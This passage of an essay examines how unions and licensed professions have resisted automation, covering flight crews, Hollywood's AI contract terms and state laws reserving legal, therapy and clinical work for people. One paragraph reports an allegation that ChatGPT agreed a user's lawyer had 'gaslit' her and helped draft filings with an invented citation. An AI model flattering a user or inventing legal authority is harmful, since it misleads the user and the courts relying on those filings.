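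The dispute became most intense over the DC-9-80, a new airliner that the regulator had approved in 1980 to fly with two pilots. President Reagan appointed a task force as part of an agreement that averted a pilots' walkout, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)*. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) told the task force that a third person could watch for other aircraft and relieve overworked pilots. Manufacturers and airlines replied that automation had reduced the workload and that a bored third person might distract the others.

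McLucas and colleagues unanimously found that two-person crews were safe and that safety did not require a third member. Two-pilot aircraft already made 42% of scheduled passenger departures in the United States, and American airlines had flown more than four million passenger flights in 1980 without a fatal accident. The task force did not claim that smaller crews had caused this record, and it accepted that the unions were sincerely concerned about safety. But the finding removed the unions' best argument for a third crew member. New airliners were built for two-person crews, and the occupation of flight engineer largely disappeared as airlines retired the older planes.

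Pilots are now defending the two-pilot cockpit. Manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly during the cruise while the other sleeps. In a study completed in 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concluded that with current cockpits, safety equal to that of two-pilot operation "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". The remaining pilot could fall asleep or become incapacitated without anyone noticing, would have nobody to cross-check decisions, and might need the toilet. A pilot woken in an emergency would be groggy at first. EASA has moved its decision on smaller crews from 2027 to 2030, and work on new European rules will now concentrate on "smart cockpit" technology for two pilots (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*).

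ALPA and its allies had campaigned against the proposals since 2023. *RCO Update* (Francis, 2025), an article published by ALPA, reports that 190 members of the US House and 35 senators signed letters supporting two-pilot crews. ALPA's president credits the campaign with stalling a plan to fly the Airbus A350 with a reduced crew by 2026. The campaign may have made a change politically harder, but EASA's technical reasons would probably have stopped it anyway.

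The protection is provisional for the same reasons. If a smart cockpit can detect an incapacitated pilot and land the plane safely, the evidence could come to favor removing the second pilot, as it did with the third crew member. Until then, the safety rule protects newcomers as well as current members, because an airline has to replace every pilot who leaves.

### Who gained from the bargains

| Case | Source of the union's power | What members obtained | Newcomers | The occupation |
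|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printers and the Linotype, 1890s | Members' skill and control of the work | Jobs running the machine | Could still enter the trade | Grew, and lasted nearly a century |
| New York printers, 1974 | Contract rules and the threat of strikes | Jobs for life, paid leave, retirement bonuses | Almost no openings | Nearly vanished from newspapers |
| Pacific dockworkers, 1960 | Work rules and the threat of strikes | Guaranteed hours, benefits and later a bonus | Outside the guarantee | Survived, with less work |
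| East and Gulf Coast dockworkers, 2025 | A strike that closed the ports | Higher pay and limits on automation | Lower pay at first | Protected until 2030, though it may shrink |
| Musicians, 1942–44 | Refusal to record | Small payments, mostly for concerts | No lasting posts | Survived, but with fewer places to play |
| Flight engineers | Federal rules and airline contracts | Delay | No seat on new aircraft | Largely disappeared |
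| Pilots today | Safety rules | The second seat, for now | Airlines still need them | Intact |

Most of the unions did more for their current members than for the future of the occupation, partly because only current members could vote. The 1,009 printers who approved the 1974 contract kept their jobs, while people who might have become printers in 1985 had no say in it. Freeman similarly concludes that New York's unions in general protected a generation of workers but seldom preserved jobs for the next.

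Employers also find such bargains affordable, because the cost falls each year as workers leave. Suppose a newspaper employs 100 printers at $20,000 a year each, and a machine leaves work for only 20. If five printers leave each year, the paper pays for 80 it does not need in the first year, 75 in the second and none after the sixteenth. The guarantee costs $13.6 million in all, after which the paper saves $1.6 million a year. If the paper instead dismissed all 80 at once and provoked a strike costing $1 million a week, the strike would cost more than the guarantee after 14 weeks.

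A buyout gets surplus printers to leave sooner. If a printer with ten years left would cost the newspaper $200,000 in wages, it could pay him $50,000 to leave and still save $150,000. Preserving the occupation would cost the newspaper money indefinitely, because it would have to replace every printer who left.

The Linotype is the clearest exception. The union successfully claimed the machine for its members because it still needed skilled operators and newspapers wanted much more type. Containers met neither condition well enough, and trade grew far more slowly than each longshoreman's output. Telephone operators in New York could move to other jobs when machines took over theirs because the telephone companies were growing fast, but this growth did not save their occupation.

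The New York subway is another exception. In 1961 the transit authority planned to test a shuttle train without a crew. The transport workers' union threatened a general strike, then won a promise that a driver would stay on board during the trial and that nobody would lose a job during the two-year contract. The drivers kept their work partly because the automated train saved less than the authority had hoped, and the authority eventually abandoned it.

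These cases are not representative, because most of the unions were unusually strong and historians are more likely to record a bargain than a quiet defeat. New York's lift operators brought the city to a halt when they went on strike in 1945, but passengers could soon operate the lifts themselves. Between 1950 and 1970 the number of operators fell from over 24,000 to about 11,000. Their union won severance pay, pensions and retraining for some of them but could not slow the change.

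## What writers' and actors' guilds have obtained on AI

Hollywood's writers and actors won their first terms on AI in 2023, while studios still depended on them. This gave them more bargaining power than New York's lift operators, who lost their jobs once passengers could run the lifts themselves.

Despite its name, the Writers Guild of America (WGA) is a union rather than a guild. It consists of two organisations, one in the western United States and one in the east, and describes both as labor unions. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, has about 160,000 members. The WGA and SAG-AFTRA negotiate with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which signs one contract with each on behalf of the major studios and streaming services. These contracts set minimum pay, and members can negotiate individually for more.

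The WGA has one power like that of a craft guild, which is to decide who gets credit for writing a film. If writers dispute a credit, a guild committee reads the drafts and the studio has to accept its ruling. The ruling also affects pay, because many later payments depend on credits. The WGA and the actors' union both forbid their members to work for companies that have not signed a union contract, and a newcomer hired by a company that has signed normally has to join or pay fees. But neither union licenses writers or actors, so a company that has not signed may hire any non-member.

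### The writers' terms of 2023

Writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023. Before the strike, the companies had refused to discuss most issues, according to a comparison of offers published by WGA (2023). On AI, they had offered annual meetings about new technology. *Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections* (2023) reports that writers feared studios would generate first drafts with AI and hire people only to revise them, which pays much less.

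The resulting clauses are in Article 72 of the memorandum of agreement (WGA, 2023). Under its opening definition, AI is not a person, so it cannot be a "writer", and its output is not "literary material", the contract's term for the stories and scripts it covers.

The next clauses protect pay and credit. A studio that gives a writer an unpublished AI text to work from must disclose that AI produced it. The text does not count as assigned material, which would reduce the writer's fee, or as source material, which could reduce the writer's credit. It also cannot disqualify the writer from "separated rights", which the originator of a story keeps, including payments for sequels.

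In an example from the contract, a studio gives Writer A an AI-generated screenplay and asks for a rewrite. The studio must pay A the minimum for a full screenplay, plus the supplement for writing one without assigned material. If it then hires Writer B to revise A's version, it owes B only the minimum for a rewrite, because B is revising a person's work.

Suppose the total minimum is $100,000 for a new screenplay and $40,000 for a rewrite, and an AI draft costs $1,000. Without Article 72, the studio could get a rewritten AI script for $41,000. Under Article 72, the same script costs at least $101,000, so the studio saves nothing by starting with AI. Studios may still use AI this way, but the clause removes their main financial reason to do so.

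The rule applies only to AI text that nobody has published or exploited. A studio might try to avoid the rule by putting an AI draft online first, so the companies also promised not to publish AI material for that purpose.

Writers may use AI if the studio consents, and the result then counts as their own literary material. A studio cannot make them use a program that writes for them, though it can require one that checks for plagiarism. Writers who work faster with AI benefit when they are paid per script, but many television writers are paid weekly, so faster work could mean fewer weeks of pay. Another part of the contract limits that risk by requiring the studio, on many series, to keep two writers besides the head writer during production, for 20 weeks each or until production ends.

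Article 72 does not expressly forbid a studio from filming an AI script that no writer has worked on. The contract defines literary material as the work of people, and only for that reason is it true that AI cannot write literary material, as Fortune (2023) summarised the deal. The main obstacles to filming such a script are copyright law and the risk of another strike.

The contract also did not stop studios from training AI on the scripts they commission, which they usually own. Each side reserved its legal rights, leaving the courts to decide whether such training was allowed. The studios did agree to meet the guild at least twice a year, if it asked, to discuss how they were using AI.

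### Replicas and synthetic performers

Studios can use AI to copy a particular actor's voice or likeness, which the contracts call a digital replica. Under the 2023 film and television contract, the studio owns any replica it makes from an actor's work on a film, but it needs the actor's consent to use it and usually has to pay again, according to SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Principal Basics* (2024). SAG-AFTRA's *Instagram Live Q & A on AI* says the studio also has to identify each film or episode and describe the use in reasonable detail.

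When members asked whether a produccould refuse to hire them for withholding consent to a digital replica, SAG-AFTRA answered that "the short answer is yes". A star can refuse and still expect to get the part, but for an actor who needs the day's pay, the right to consent mainly means finding out about the replica before taking the job.

A synthetic performer is an AI-made character that looks human but is not recognisable as any real person and has no human voice. No individual actor can give or withhold consent for it, so the union has to act for its members. In 2023 the studios agreed to notify SAG-AFTRA before using one and to bargain over it. According to SAG-AFTRA, a producer needs an actor's consent if it uses the actor's name and features to prompt an AI system and the result has that actor's recognisable eyes or nose.

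Under SAG-AFTRA's 2025 commercials contract, an advertiser that uses a replica in place of an actor's performance must pay at least 1.5 times the minimum session fee, plus the usual fees for showing the commercial, according to ILN IP Insider's *New SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contract Is Now in Effect* (2025). The advertiser must also normally give 48 hours' notice before creating or using a replica, DLA Piper (2025) reports. The contract generally allows advertisers to use synthetic performers as long as saving money is not their main motive. That condition will be hard to enforce, since an advertiser can usually give another reason.

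Video game performers went on strike over AI in July 2024. A game company that has recorded an actor's voice can use a replica to generate new lines for years. The agreement that union members ratified in July 2025 requires disclosure and consent for replicas, and lets performers suspend their consent to new material during a strike. Without that right, a company could keep generating new lines from a striking actor's replica.

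### What the unions asked for in 2026

Both film and television contracts came up for renewal in 2026, and both unions settled without a strike.

More than 97% of voting WGA members approved a list of demands that included expanding the AI protections, according to TheWrap's *WGA Members Approve Bargaining Agenda That Addresses Pay, Health Care and AI*. The A.V. Club's *The WGA wants residuals for writers whose work is fed into AI* reported that the guild also wanted writers to be paid when companies fed their scripts into AI systems.

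The agreement published by WGA (2026) keeps all the 2023 terms and adds a requirement that companies notify the guild when they sell a licence to train AI on scripts. The guild can then ask for a meeting about the licence, "including remuneration, if any", but the company does not have to pay writers anything. The requirement covers only licences to unaffiliated firms for commercial AI systems that are open to the public, so a studio that trained a private model for its own use would not have to give notice under this clause.

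The Writers Guild of America's (WGA) main concern was its health fund, which gains at least $321 million over four years, including $280 million in new money from the companies, according to the WGA. Most minimum rates rise by 1.5% in the first year and 3% in each of the next three, a total of about 11%, compared with about 13% over three years under the 2023 contract. Fortune (2026) reported that the two sides reached the deal after roughly three weeks of talks. Of the 4,738 members who voted, 90.4% approved it, according to TheWrap's *WGA Members Overwhelmingly Vote to Ratify New Studio Deal With 90.4% Approval* (2026).

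Observers expected SAG-AFTRA to ask for a "Tilly tax", named after Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated actress. A production that used a synthetic performer would have paid into a fund what a union actor would have earned in the role. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* reports studio sources as saying that the companies would not consider the tax, because they had not yet used synthetic performers and did not want to set terms for a hypothetical case.

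The studios instead accepted "a principle strongly favoring human performances", according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). They also said they do not intend to use a synthetic in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the production. The synthetic has to be better for the purpose than a replica of a real actor, who would have to consent and be paid. To use one, a studio must notify the union and bargain on a strict schedule. If the studio breaks these commitments, the union can go to arbitration and seek damages greater than an actor's pay.

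The contract does not define "significant additional value". The union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, told TheWrap that this uncertainty is itself a deterrent, and that a production would have to allow about a month in its schedule for bargaining and arbitration.

How well the clause works depends on the arbitrators. Suppose an actor would cost $50,000 and a synthetic performer $10,000. A Tilly tax of $50,000 would always cancel the $40,000 saving. If an arbitrator would award $100,000, the threat of damages cancels the saving only when the studio thinks it has at least a 40% chance of losing. If the first rulings favour studios, they will lower that estimate and the clause will deter very little.

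Actors gained more on replicas. A studio that uses a replica it did not make must now pay at least the minimum daily rate, plus residuals if a live performance would have earned them. For films that start shooting from July 2027, studios will need consent to dub an actor into another language with a replica. They cannot use a replica during a strike if the actor could have refused to do the work. The contract also covers replicas that studios make from ordinary footage without scanning anyone.

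SAG-AFTRA's members approved the contract by 91.4% (Screen Daily), but turnout was only about 19% (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*, 2026). In 2023, 78.33% voted yes on a turnout of 38.15% (SAG-AFTRA, 2023). The share of all eligible members who voted yes therefore fell from about 30% to 17%, so the larger majority does not show that more actors supported the deal.

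Film and television directors negotiated separately. The Directors Guild of America reports that they renewed a rule that a person must do a director's work, and won an employer-funded training programme and control over AI-generated footage (DGA, 2026).

The writers' and actors' contracts leave studios a good deal of freedom.

| Use of AI | What the studio must do | What the studio may still do |
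|---|---|---|
| Giving a writer an AI draft to revise | Disclose it and pay for a new script | Choose the story and keep the draft |
| Using a replica of an actor | Get consent in most cases, and usually pay | Hire someone else if the actor refuses |
| Putting a synthetic in a human role | Notify the union, bargain and justify the choice | Use it if the union or an arbitrator accepts the reason |
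| Selling a licence to train public AI systems on scripts or performances | Notify the union and meet it on request | Keep all the money |

### Why there is less work

Jobs in film and television have fallen sharply since 2023, but AI does not seem to be the main cause. The WGA's western branch counted 1,819 television writing jobs in the 2023–24 season, 42% fewer than in the season before. The strike stopped work for much of that period, so part of the fall was temporary. But in 2026, the WGA still described an industry contraction that had reduced jobs and strained the health fund. A news story on ArcaMax attributes the shortage of work to studios making fewer films and series and productions moving overseas.

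The unions' own accounts support this explanation. Before the 2026 talks, the WGA's negotiators said that the 2023 protections had held up and that studios were not trying to replace writers with AI. The negotiators had reason to praise terms they had won, but also to emphasise any threat from AI before asking for more protection. The studios' statement that synthetic actors were still hypothetical also supports this explanation.

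If AI starts to replace writers, the number of writers per series should fall as well as the number of series. Suppose 100 series employ eight writers each, or 800 in all. If studios cut production to 60 series, 320 jobs disappear solely because there are fewer series. If each remaining series then employs only six writers, another 120 jobs disappear. AI could be responsible for some of those 120, although studios can also shrink writing staffs to save money.

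The same evidence limits how much can be attributed to the contracts. They may have discouraged studios from replacing people, but studios may also have had little use for the technology so far. Clauses on AI also cannot make studios produce more series.

### Enforcing the clauses

The unions can take a studio to arbitration, but first they have to find out that it used AI. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the WGA asks members to contact the guild if an employer gives them AI material or asks them to use AI. But if an executive pastes a chatbot's outline into an email as his own idea, the writer may never learn that the studio should have disclosed its use of AI.

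AI performances are easier to notice because the public sees or hears them. In May 2025 SAG-AFTRA filed an unfair labour practice charge against a subsidiary of Epic Games, which makes the video game *Fortnite*. The game had used AI to reproduce James Earl Jones's voice as Darth Vader, with his family's permission. The union objected that the company had not bargained with it first, and pointed out that other actors had been paid to imitate that voice in games. The union wants a say in such uses because other performers can lose work when one consents to being reproduced.

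Writers have less control over AI training, because the studios usually own the scripts and decide whether to sue. In December 2024 the WGA wrote to the heads of seven media companies, urging them to stop AI firms from taking writers' work. In October 2026 the guild joined two briefs supporting *The New York Times* in its copyright case against Microsoft and OpenAI. A victory for copyright owners could force AI companies to buy licences, but under the 2026 contract the studios would not have to share the licence income with writers.

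A larger gap is that the contracts bind only the companies that have signed them. The unions can normally put pressure on other producers by keeping members from working for them, but this works only if the producer needs experienced actors and writers. If a producer made a whole film with AI, the unions could do little to stop it, though audiences would still have to want to see it.

Some work may also move to formats with weaker terms, such as vertical programmes, or micro-dramas, which are short series for mobile phones. Under the 2026 SAG-AFTRA contract, studios can negotiate pay for these programmes freely and do not have to follow all the usual conditions. If a studio goes beyond experiments, the union may ask to discuss better terms. If the talks fail, the union can only publish recommendations for its members.

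### Why the studios agreed

The unions had an advantage that the guild towns lacked in trying to keep out the ribbon loom. A small number of companies make most of Hollywood's films and series, and they bargain together. Because its main rivals accept the same limits on AI, a studio does not have to fear that they will undersell it. Foreign producers and AI-only companies weaken this advantage, but they have not yet replaced the major studios.

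The unions can also stop production by striking. The writers' strike moved the studios from offering annual meetings to accepting enforceable rules on pay and credit. In 2026, when neither union went on strike, the companies refused to pay for AI training or synthetic performers and agreed mostly to notices, meetings and arbitration. The 2023 strikes may still have helped, since the studios had reason to avoid a repeat. But the industry's contraction weakens the unions, because members who have had little work are less able to afford a strike, and studios that plan fewer productions lose less from one.

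Copyright law gives studios a reason of their own to employ writers. In the United States, copyright protects only what a human author created, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). A studio that filmed an unedited AI script might be unable to stop a competitor from reusing the dialogue. Because of this risk, the studios reserved the right in Article 72 to reject a writer's use of AI if it could weaken their copyright.

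The copyright rule protects human authorship rather than any set number of jobs. If one writer substantially revises an AI draft, the studio can claim copyright in that writer's contribution, even if it would once have hired several people. Actors benefit even less, because a film with a synthetic performer can still have a human writer, director and editor whose work qualifies for copyright.

The writers' contract runs until 1 May 2030 and the actors' until 30 June 2030. The unions agreed to four years instead of the usual three, so they must wait an extra year before they can renegotiate the AI terms under the threat of a strike.

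## Whether licensed professions can reserve tasks for people

A licensed profession's protection is written into law and lasts until a legislature or court changes it, while Hollywood's unions will have to bargain over AI again in 2030. In *Managing the AI Backlash* (August 2023), Edoardo Campanella predicted that professional bodies would use this advantage by asking sympathetic politicians for rules to control AI. He sees these bodies as descendants of the craft guilds, which he thought were a better precedent than the Luddites because nobody can smash a digital tool.

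He also predicted that doctors would insist on making the final decision in diagnosis, and that some professions would forbid the automation of certain tasks or limit AI's access to client data. Partners in law firms would welcome tools that did their associates' work, as long as the partners kept their own work. He expected more resistance in Europe than in the United States, and thought AI was unlikely to revive trade unions.

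He wrongly claims, as one of his precedents, that scribes' guilds kept the printing press from wide use until the eighteenth century. Printers were working in more than 200 European towns by 1500. His forecast does not depend on this example, and much of the forecast has come true. The main surprises are that a trade union has led one of the most successful campaigns and that American states have passed many of the new restrictions.

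### Practising law without a licence

American states generally forbid unauthorised practice of law, which means practising law for someone else without a licence. People may still represent themselves, and anyone may publish general information, such as a guide to divorce. Software is hard to classify as either legal practice or general information. A blank form resembles a published guide, but a chatbot that reads a person's letters and drafts a motion does much of what a lawyer would do.

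Rules on who could practise law were once much looser. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) reports that New Hampshire gave every citizen over 21 the right to practise in 1842, and that Indiana's 1851 constitution gave it to every voter. Illinois was stricter. In 1841 its Supreme Court rejected a brief signed by an unlicensed agent, reasoning that the law protected clients from unskilled "pretenders". Companies later began to do legal work without lawyers. Illinois barred corporations from providing legal services in 1917, which protected lawyers from a new competitor as well as clients from bad advice.

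A pending case in Illinois could decide whether such rules cover a chatbot. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim with an insurer, Nippon Life, in January 2024. A year later her lawyer told her that she could not reopen it. Nippon alleges that she put the correspondence into ChatGPT and received a reply agreeing that the lawyer had "gaslit" her. She dismissed her lawyers and, according to Nippon, used ChatGPT to write more than 60 filings, one with an invented citation, in two lawsuits. Nippon is suing OpenAI, ChatGPT's maker, for unauthorised practice of law and for interfering with the settlement.

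The unauthorised-practice claim depends on who did the legal work. Kalish argues that a friend who had given Dela Torre the same help would clearly have broken the law. But if ChatGPT is only a tool, she was representing herself, which is legal. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a helpful tool that widens access to justice, and says it cannot have the knowledge or intent that some of Nippon's claims require. Nippon replies that it is suing OpenAI, not ChatGPT, and that OpenAI is responsible for the tool it built.

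The court had not ruled when Kalish wrote in October 2026. Nippon relied on the older statute against unlicensed individuals, although Kalish thinks the 1917 ban on corporations is the more obvious fit. A win for OpenAI may therefore not settle the issue, because another plaintiff could still try the 1917 law. Nippon is an insurer that had to answer the filings, not an association of lawyers who had lost work.

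### New rules for chatbots and for lawyers

In a more direct approach, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S7263A* (2025) would make companies that run chatbots liable for harm caused by chatbot advice that the law reserves for licensed professionals. Gonzalez (2026), in *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill*, compares such a chatbot to a person who pretends to be a doctor and makes a patient sick. Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors* reports that the sponsors' memo quotes a newspaper article about warnings from the American Psychological Association. The Consumer Technology Association, which represents more than 1,200 companies, opposes the bill, according to Clark (2026), in *NY Chatbot Bill Drawing Tech Resistance*.

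Oliver Roberts, a lawyer who also runs an AI business, criticises the bill in Bloomberg Government's *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026). He points out that a company could be liable even if its chatbot made clear it was not a lawyer. He expects companies to disable legal features, which would hurt people who cannot afford a lawyer and could be a "windfall for lawyers". The version he reviewed also exempted developers that license their models to other companies, even though those developers control much of what a chatbot produces.

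Liability can work like a ban even when the risk is small. Suppose a company earns two cents from each legal answer, and one answer in 100,000 leads to a $10,000 award. The awards would cost an average of ten cents per answer, so the company would do better to refuse legal questions. But the New York bill has not passed. The Senate sent it to the Rules Committee on 5 June 2026, according to LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025).

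California's Senate Bill 574 regulates lawyers rather than chatbots. From 1 January 2027, it will forbid lawyers to delegate the practice of law to generative AI, according to *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys' generative AI use* (Carolino, 2026). Lawyers will also have to keep confidential information out of generative AI systems and personally check every citation they file in court. The law firm Holland & Knight reads the statute as allowing AI to help with research, drafting and document review, as long as a lawyer remains responsible for the legal judgment.

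The statute fits two of Campanella's predictions. It limits AI's access to client data, and it reserves the final judgment for a lawyer while leaving much of an associate's work open to machines. The rule on citations preserves only a little work. If a brief has 30 citations and each takes five minutes to check, the lawyer spends two and a half hours checking them, whether an associate or a model wrote the brief.

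### England's approval of an AI law firm

England reserves much less legal work than American states do. Only six activities require authorisation, including conducting litigation and speaking for a client in court, and anyone may sell legal advice. The British government recently named four companies as good examples of AI widening access to justice. Three are unregulated, according to *Government highlights unregulated firms aiding justice with AI* (Rose, 2026). They are a divorce service, an employment law service and an assistant that explains people's rights and helps them prepare documents.

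In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) approved Garfield.Law as the first purely AI-based law firm in England and Wales. The firm needed authorisation because it pursues unpaid debts through the small claims court. It handles debts of up to £10,000, and its services start at £2, according to Law360's *SRA OKs 1st AI Law Firm* (2025). The AI cannot propose case law, because models tend to make up cases, and it takes no step without the client's approval. Named solicitors are accountable for everything the AI produces, and the firm must carry insurance.

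The Law Society, the solicitors' association, did not try to stop it. Its head called the approval a "significant milestone" and asked for safeguards, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Safeguards essential in era of AI-driven law* (2025). This does not support Campanella's view that Europe would resist more. But England had opened its legal market to outside owners long before, so it is a poor test of how French or German lawyers would react.

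The SRA's announcement sets no limit on how many claims each solicitor may be responsible for. If a solicitor's time costs £60 an hour, two minutes of checking would cost the full price of a £2 service. Garfield may not be taking clients from solicitors, though, since few people would pay a solicitor several hundred pounds to recover a debt of £500.

Software can also bring lawyers work. Lawfairy, another regulated firm, uses fixed legal rules to assess a person's immigration options for £149, then refers those who want advice to solicitors. *First satisfied client for groundbreaking technology-only law firm* (Rose, 2026) describes a Swiss client whose adviser had prepared an application in the wrong visa category. Lawfairy identified the right one, and a solicitor took the corrected application to approval. The case shows how software could take over the first stage of legal work and leave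 the later stages to a professional, though one success at a firm that is still testing its service proves little.

Two American states have also loosened their rules. In 2020 Utah's Supreme Court created a "sandbox" in which approved companies can offer legal services that would otherwise count as unauthorised practice, including services provided by software. Arizona has let non-lawyers own law firms since 2021, but it still reserves legal work for licensed people. Ownership could still affect automation, because partners who bill by the hour lose fees when a machine saves time, while an outside investor may see a chance to win clients with lower prices.

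### Therapy by chatbot

Illinois passed one of the first laws that specifically bar AI from providing a service and reserve it for people. The Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act took effect in August 2025 with the support of the state's branch of the National Association of Social Workers. It forbids companies to offer therapy through AI. Licensed therapists may not let AI make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapy with a client, and they must review any treatment plan that AI drafts. They may still use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but need the client's written consent to use it on recorded sessions. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000.

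According to *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026), Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont had banned these chatbots by November 2026. Moen (2026), in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, lists six states with laws aimed at such services. That list omits Colorado and Maine but includes Utah, which regulates mental-health chatbots without banning them.

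California nearly joined them, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Senate Bill 903, as The Professions Cloud's *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)* (2026) reports. The bill would have forbidden companies to offer psychotherapy through companion chatbots, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson's *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (2026). It would also have required licensed professionals to approve certain uses of AI, such as screening patients or detecting their mental states. The bill's author wanted AI to support clinicians but not to practise psychotherapy, according to Ibarra's *As AI ‘Therapists’ Dish Out Advice* (2026).

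A ban can stop a company from advertising an AI therapist, but stopping people from confiding in a general chatbot is much harder. Moen counts eleven states that require companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI and refer users in crisis to help. Such rules may make these conversations safer, but they do not reserve the work for therapists.

### The nurses' law in California

Newsom did sign a broader health care law, Assembly Bill 1979. The California Nurses Association, a union, sponsored it, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026). The board, which licenses therapists, also supported the bill. The California Hospital Association urged legislators to reject it unless they amended it. Writing for the association, Farouk (2026) argued in *AB 1979 (Bonta)* that AI helps clinicians detect disease early and reduces burnout.

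The law forbids health facilities, clinics and group practices to let AI independently perform a clinical function that requires a licence. According to the Medical Board of California (2026), they also may not use AI to guide unlicensed staff through such a function. The second prohibition may matter more to nurses. If a nurse costs $60 an hour, an unlicensed assistant $25 and an AI system $5, a hospital would save $30 an hour by replacing the nurse with an assistant directed by the AI, even if the AI could not touch a patient.

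Clinicians may still use AI for advice, but their employer must let them exercise independent judgment. Campanella expected doctors to demand the last word, and this requirement comes close to giving it to them. A related measure, Assembly Bill 2575, protects health workers who override an AI system's advice. According to Tobey and colleagues, it would also stop the companies that make or use such a system from blaming the worker's choice when a patient sues. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the governor signed limits on how AI can override workers.

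The campaign's leaders mainly cited patient safety but also mentioned jobs. Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Federation of Labor Unions, said that AB 2575 ensures that AI tools "do not replace our jobs", according to National Nurses United (2026). Both concerns may be sincere. The campaign's success counts against Campanella's doubt that AI would revive unions, although nurses were already well organised.

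### Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

By contrast, Utah began a trial in January 2026 that allows the company Doctronic to use AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 common medicines without a doctor approving each one. The trial excludes controlled drugs, such as strong painkillers. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, after which the AI can act alone. The company carries malpractice insurance that covers the AI. The American Medical Association warned that removing doctors from such decisions could endanger patients.

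The task Utah chose carries limited risk because a human clinician has already decided that the patient needs the medicine. But the AI still has to detect changes such as a new illness or another drug that interacts with the first. The Healthy Technology Act, a federal bill introduced in January 2025, would go further. It would let an AI system qualify as a prescriber if the state authorised it and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had approved or cleared it.

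### Online eye tests

Optometrists had a similar dispute a decade earlier. In 2015 a Chicago company called Opternative began selling an online eye test for about $40. Customers looked at images on a computer and answered questions on their phone. An eye doctor then reviewed the results and, if satisfied, signed a prescription for glasses or contact lenses.

The American Optometric Association complained to the FDA in 2016, and optometrists supported state restrictions. They argued that a visit to an optometrist can reveal diseases, such as glaucoma, that an online vision test would miss. South Carolina's legislature passed a bill banning prescriptions based only on data from an automated eye test. Governor Nikki Haley vetoed it, arguing that it used health rules to protect one industry from competition, but the legislature overrode her veto.

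A doctor already signed every Opternative prescription, so a sign-off rule would not have stopped the company. South Carolina went further by controlling how the doctor could obtain the data for a prescription. This protected optometrists more, because one doctor could review online results from many towns, while an in-person exam needs someone nearby.

Opternative sued South Carolina, and in 2021 an appeals court revived the case, which a lower court had dismissed. The company had more trouble with the FDA, which warned it in 2017 that it was selling its test without the necessary clearance. It changed its name to Visibly and withdrew the test in 2019. In 2022 the FDA cleared a narrower product that measures how clearly a person sees. A doctor can use the result when deciding whether to renew an existing prescription, but the test does not calculate a new one.

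State law and federal device rules both slowed the company, so its history does not show what licensing achieved alone. The safety argument for the state law was mixed. Skipping one visit may do little harm to a young adult whose sight has not changed, but it could do considerable harm to a person with early glaucoma. A rule that required regular health checks and left customers free to test their lenses online would have addressed the risk while protecting optometrists less.

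### Why radiologists still have work

Radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, are the best-known example of a profession that AI was supposed to replace. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training them. In 2025 American programmes offered a record number of training places in diagnostic radiology, about 1,200, and radiologists earned around half a million dollars a year on average. Many hospitals struggled to fill radiology vacancies.

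Licensing is only one possible reason. Demand for scans has grown as the population has aged and doctors have ordered more of them. Most AI tools look for particular problems, such as a stroke or a lung nodule, and can do worse on scans from a hospital whose machines or patients differ from those in their training data. Besides reading scans, radiologists advise other doctors, supervise examinations and carry out procedures.

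A hypothetical hospital group with 100 radiologists shows how much growth in demand and the mix of tasks could explain. Suppose the radiologists spend 40% of their time reading scans, demand for all their services rises by 30%, and no law prevents the hospitals from using AI.

| Share of reading time that AI saves | Radiologists needed after demand grows by 30% |
|---|---|
| None | 130 |
| One third | 113 |
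| 58% | 100 |
| All of it | 78 |

The group would need fewer radiologists than it started with only if AI saved more than 58% of reading time. If AI did all the reading, the group would still need 78 radiologists. Current employment is therefore weak evidence of how strong the legal protection is, because growing demand and limited tools could have produced the same result without it.

Payment rules and liability become more important as the tools improve. Medicare pays a doctor to interpret a scan. Suppose that fee is $40 and an AI reading costs $2. A hospital that used the AI alone would save the doctor's time but lose the $40, so it has little reason to try. If it were sued over a missed cancer, it would also have to defend itself without a doctor who had looked at the scan. Payment rules and liability therefore give hospitals a reason to keep a radiologist on each case, but they don't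 explain why hospitals want more radiologists than before.

It is not possible to say what share of today's jobs each cause accounts for. The most plausible explanation is that growing demand accounts for most of the hiring, and technical limits have so far kept AI from offsetting it. Liability, payment and licensing rules help ensure that a doctor still signs the report. If AI could read nearly all scans reliably, those rules would be the main barrier to job losses, and pressure to change them would grow.

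### Comparing licensed and unlicensed workers

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared AI adoption or job losses in licensed and unlicensed occupations whose tasks AI can do equally well.

The closest evidence concerns recessions. *Does Occupational Licensing Reduce Job Loss During Recessions?*, a 2024 working paper, notes that licensed workers can take unlicensed jobs, but the law stops unlicensed workers from replacing licensed ones. It uses differences in state licensing laws to compare the two groups' unemployment before and after the Great Recession and the COVID-19 recession, adjusting for workers' ability. Licensing kept workers' unemployment rate 1.11 percentage points lower than it would otherwise have been in the first recession and 0.82 points lower in the second.

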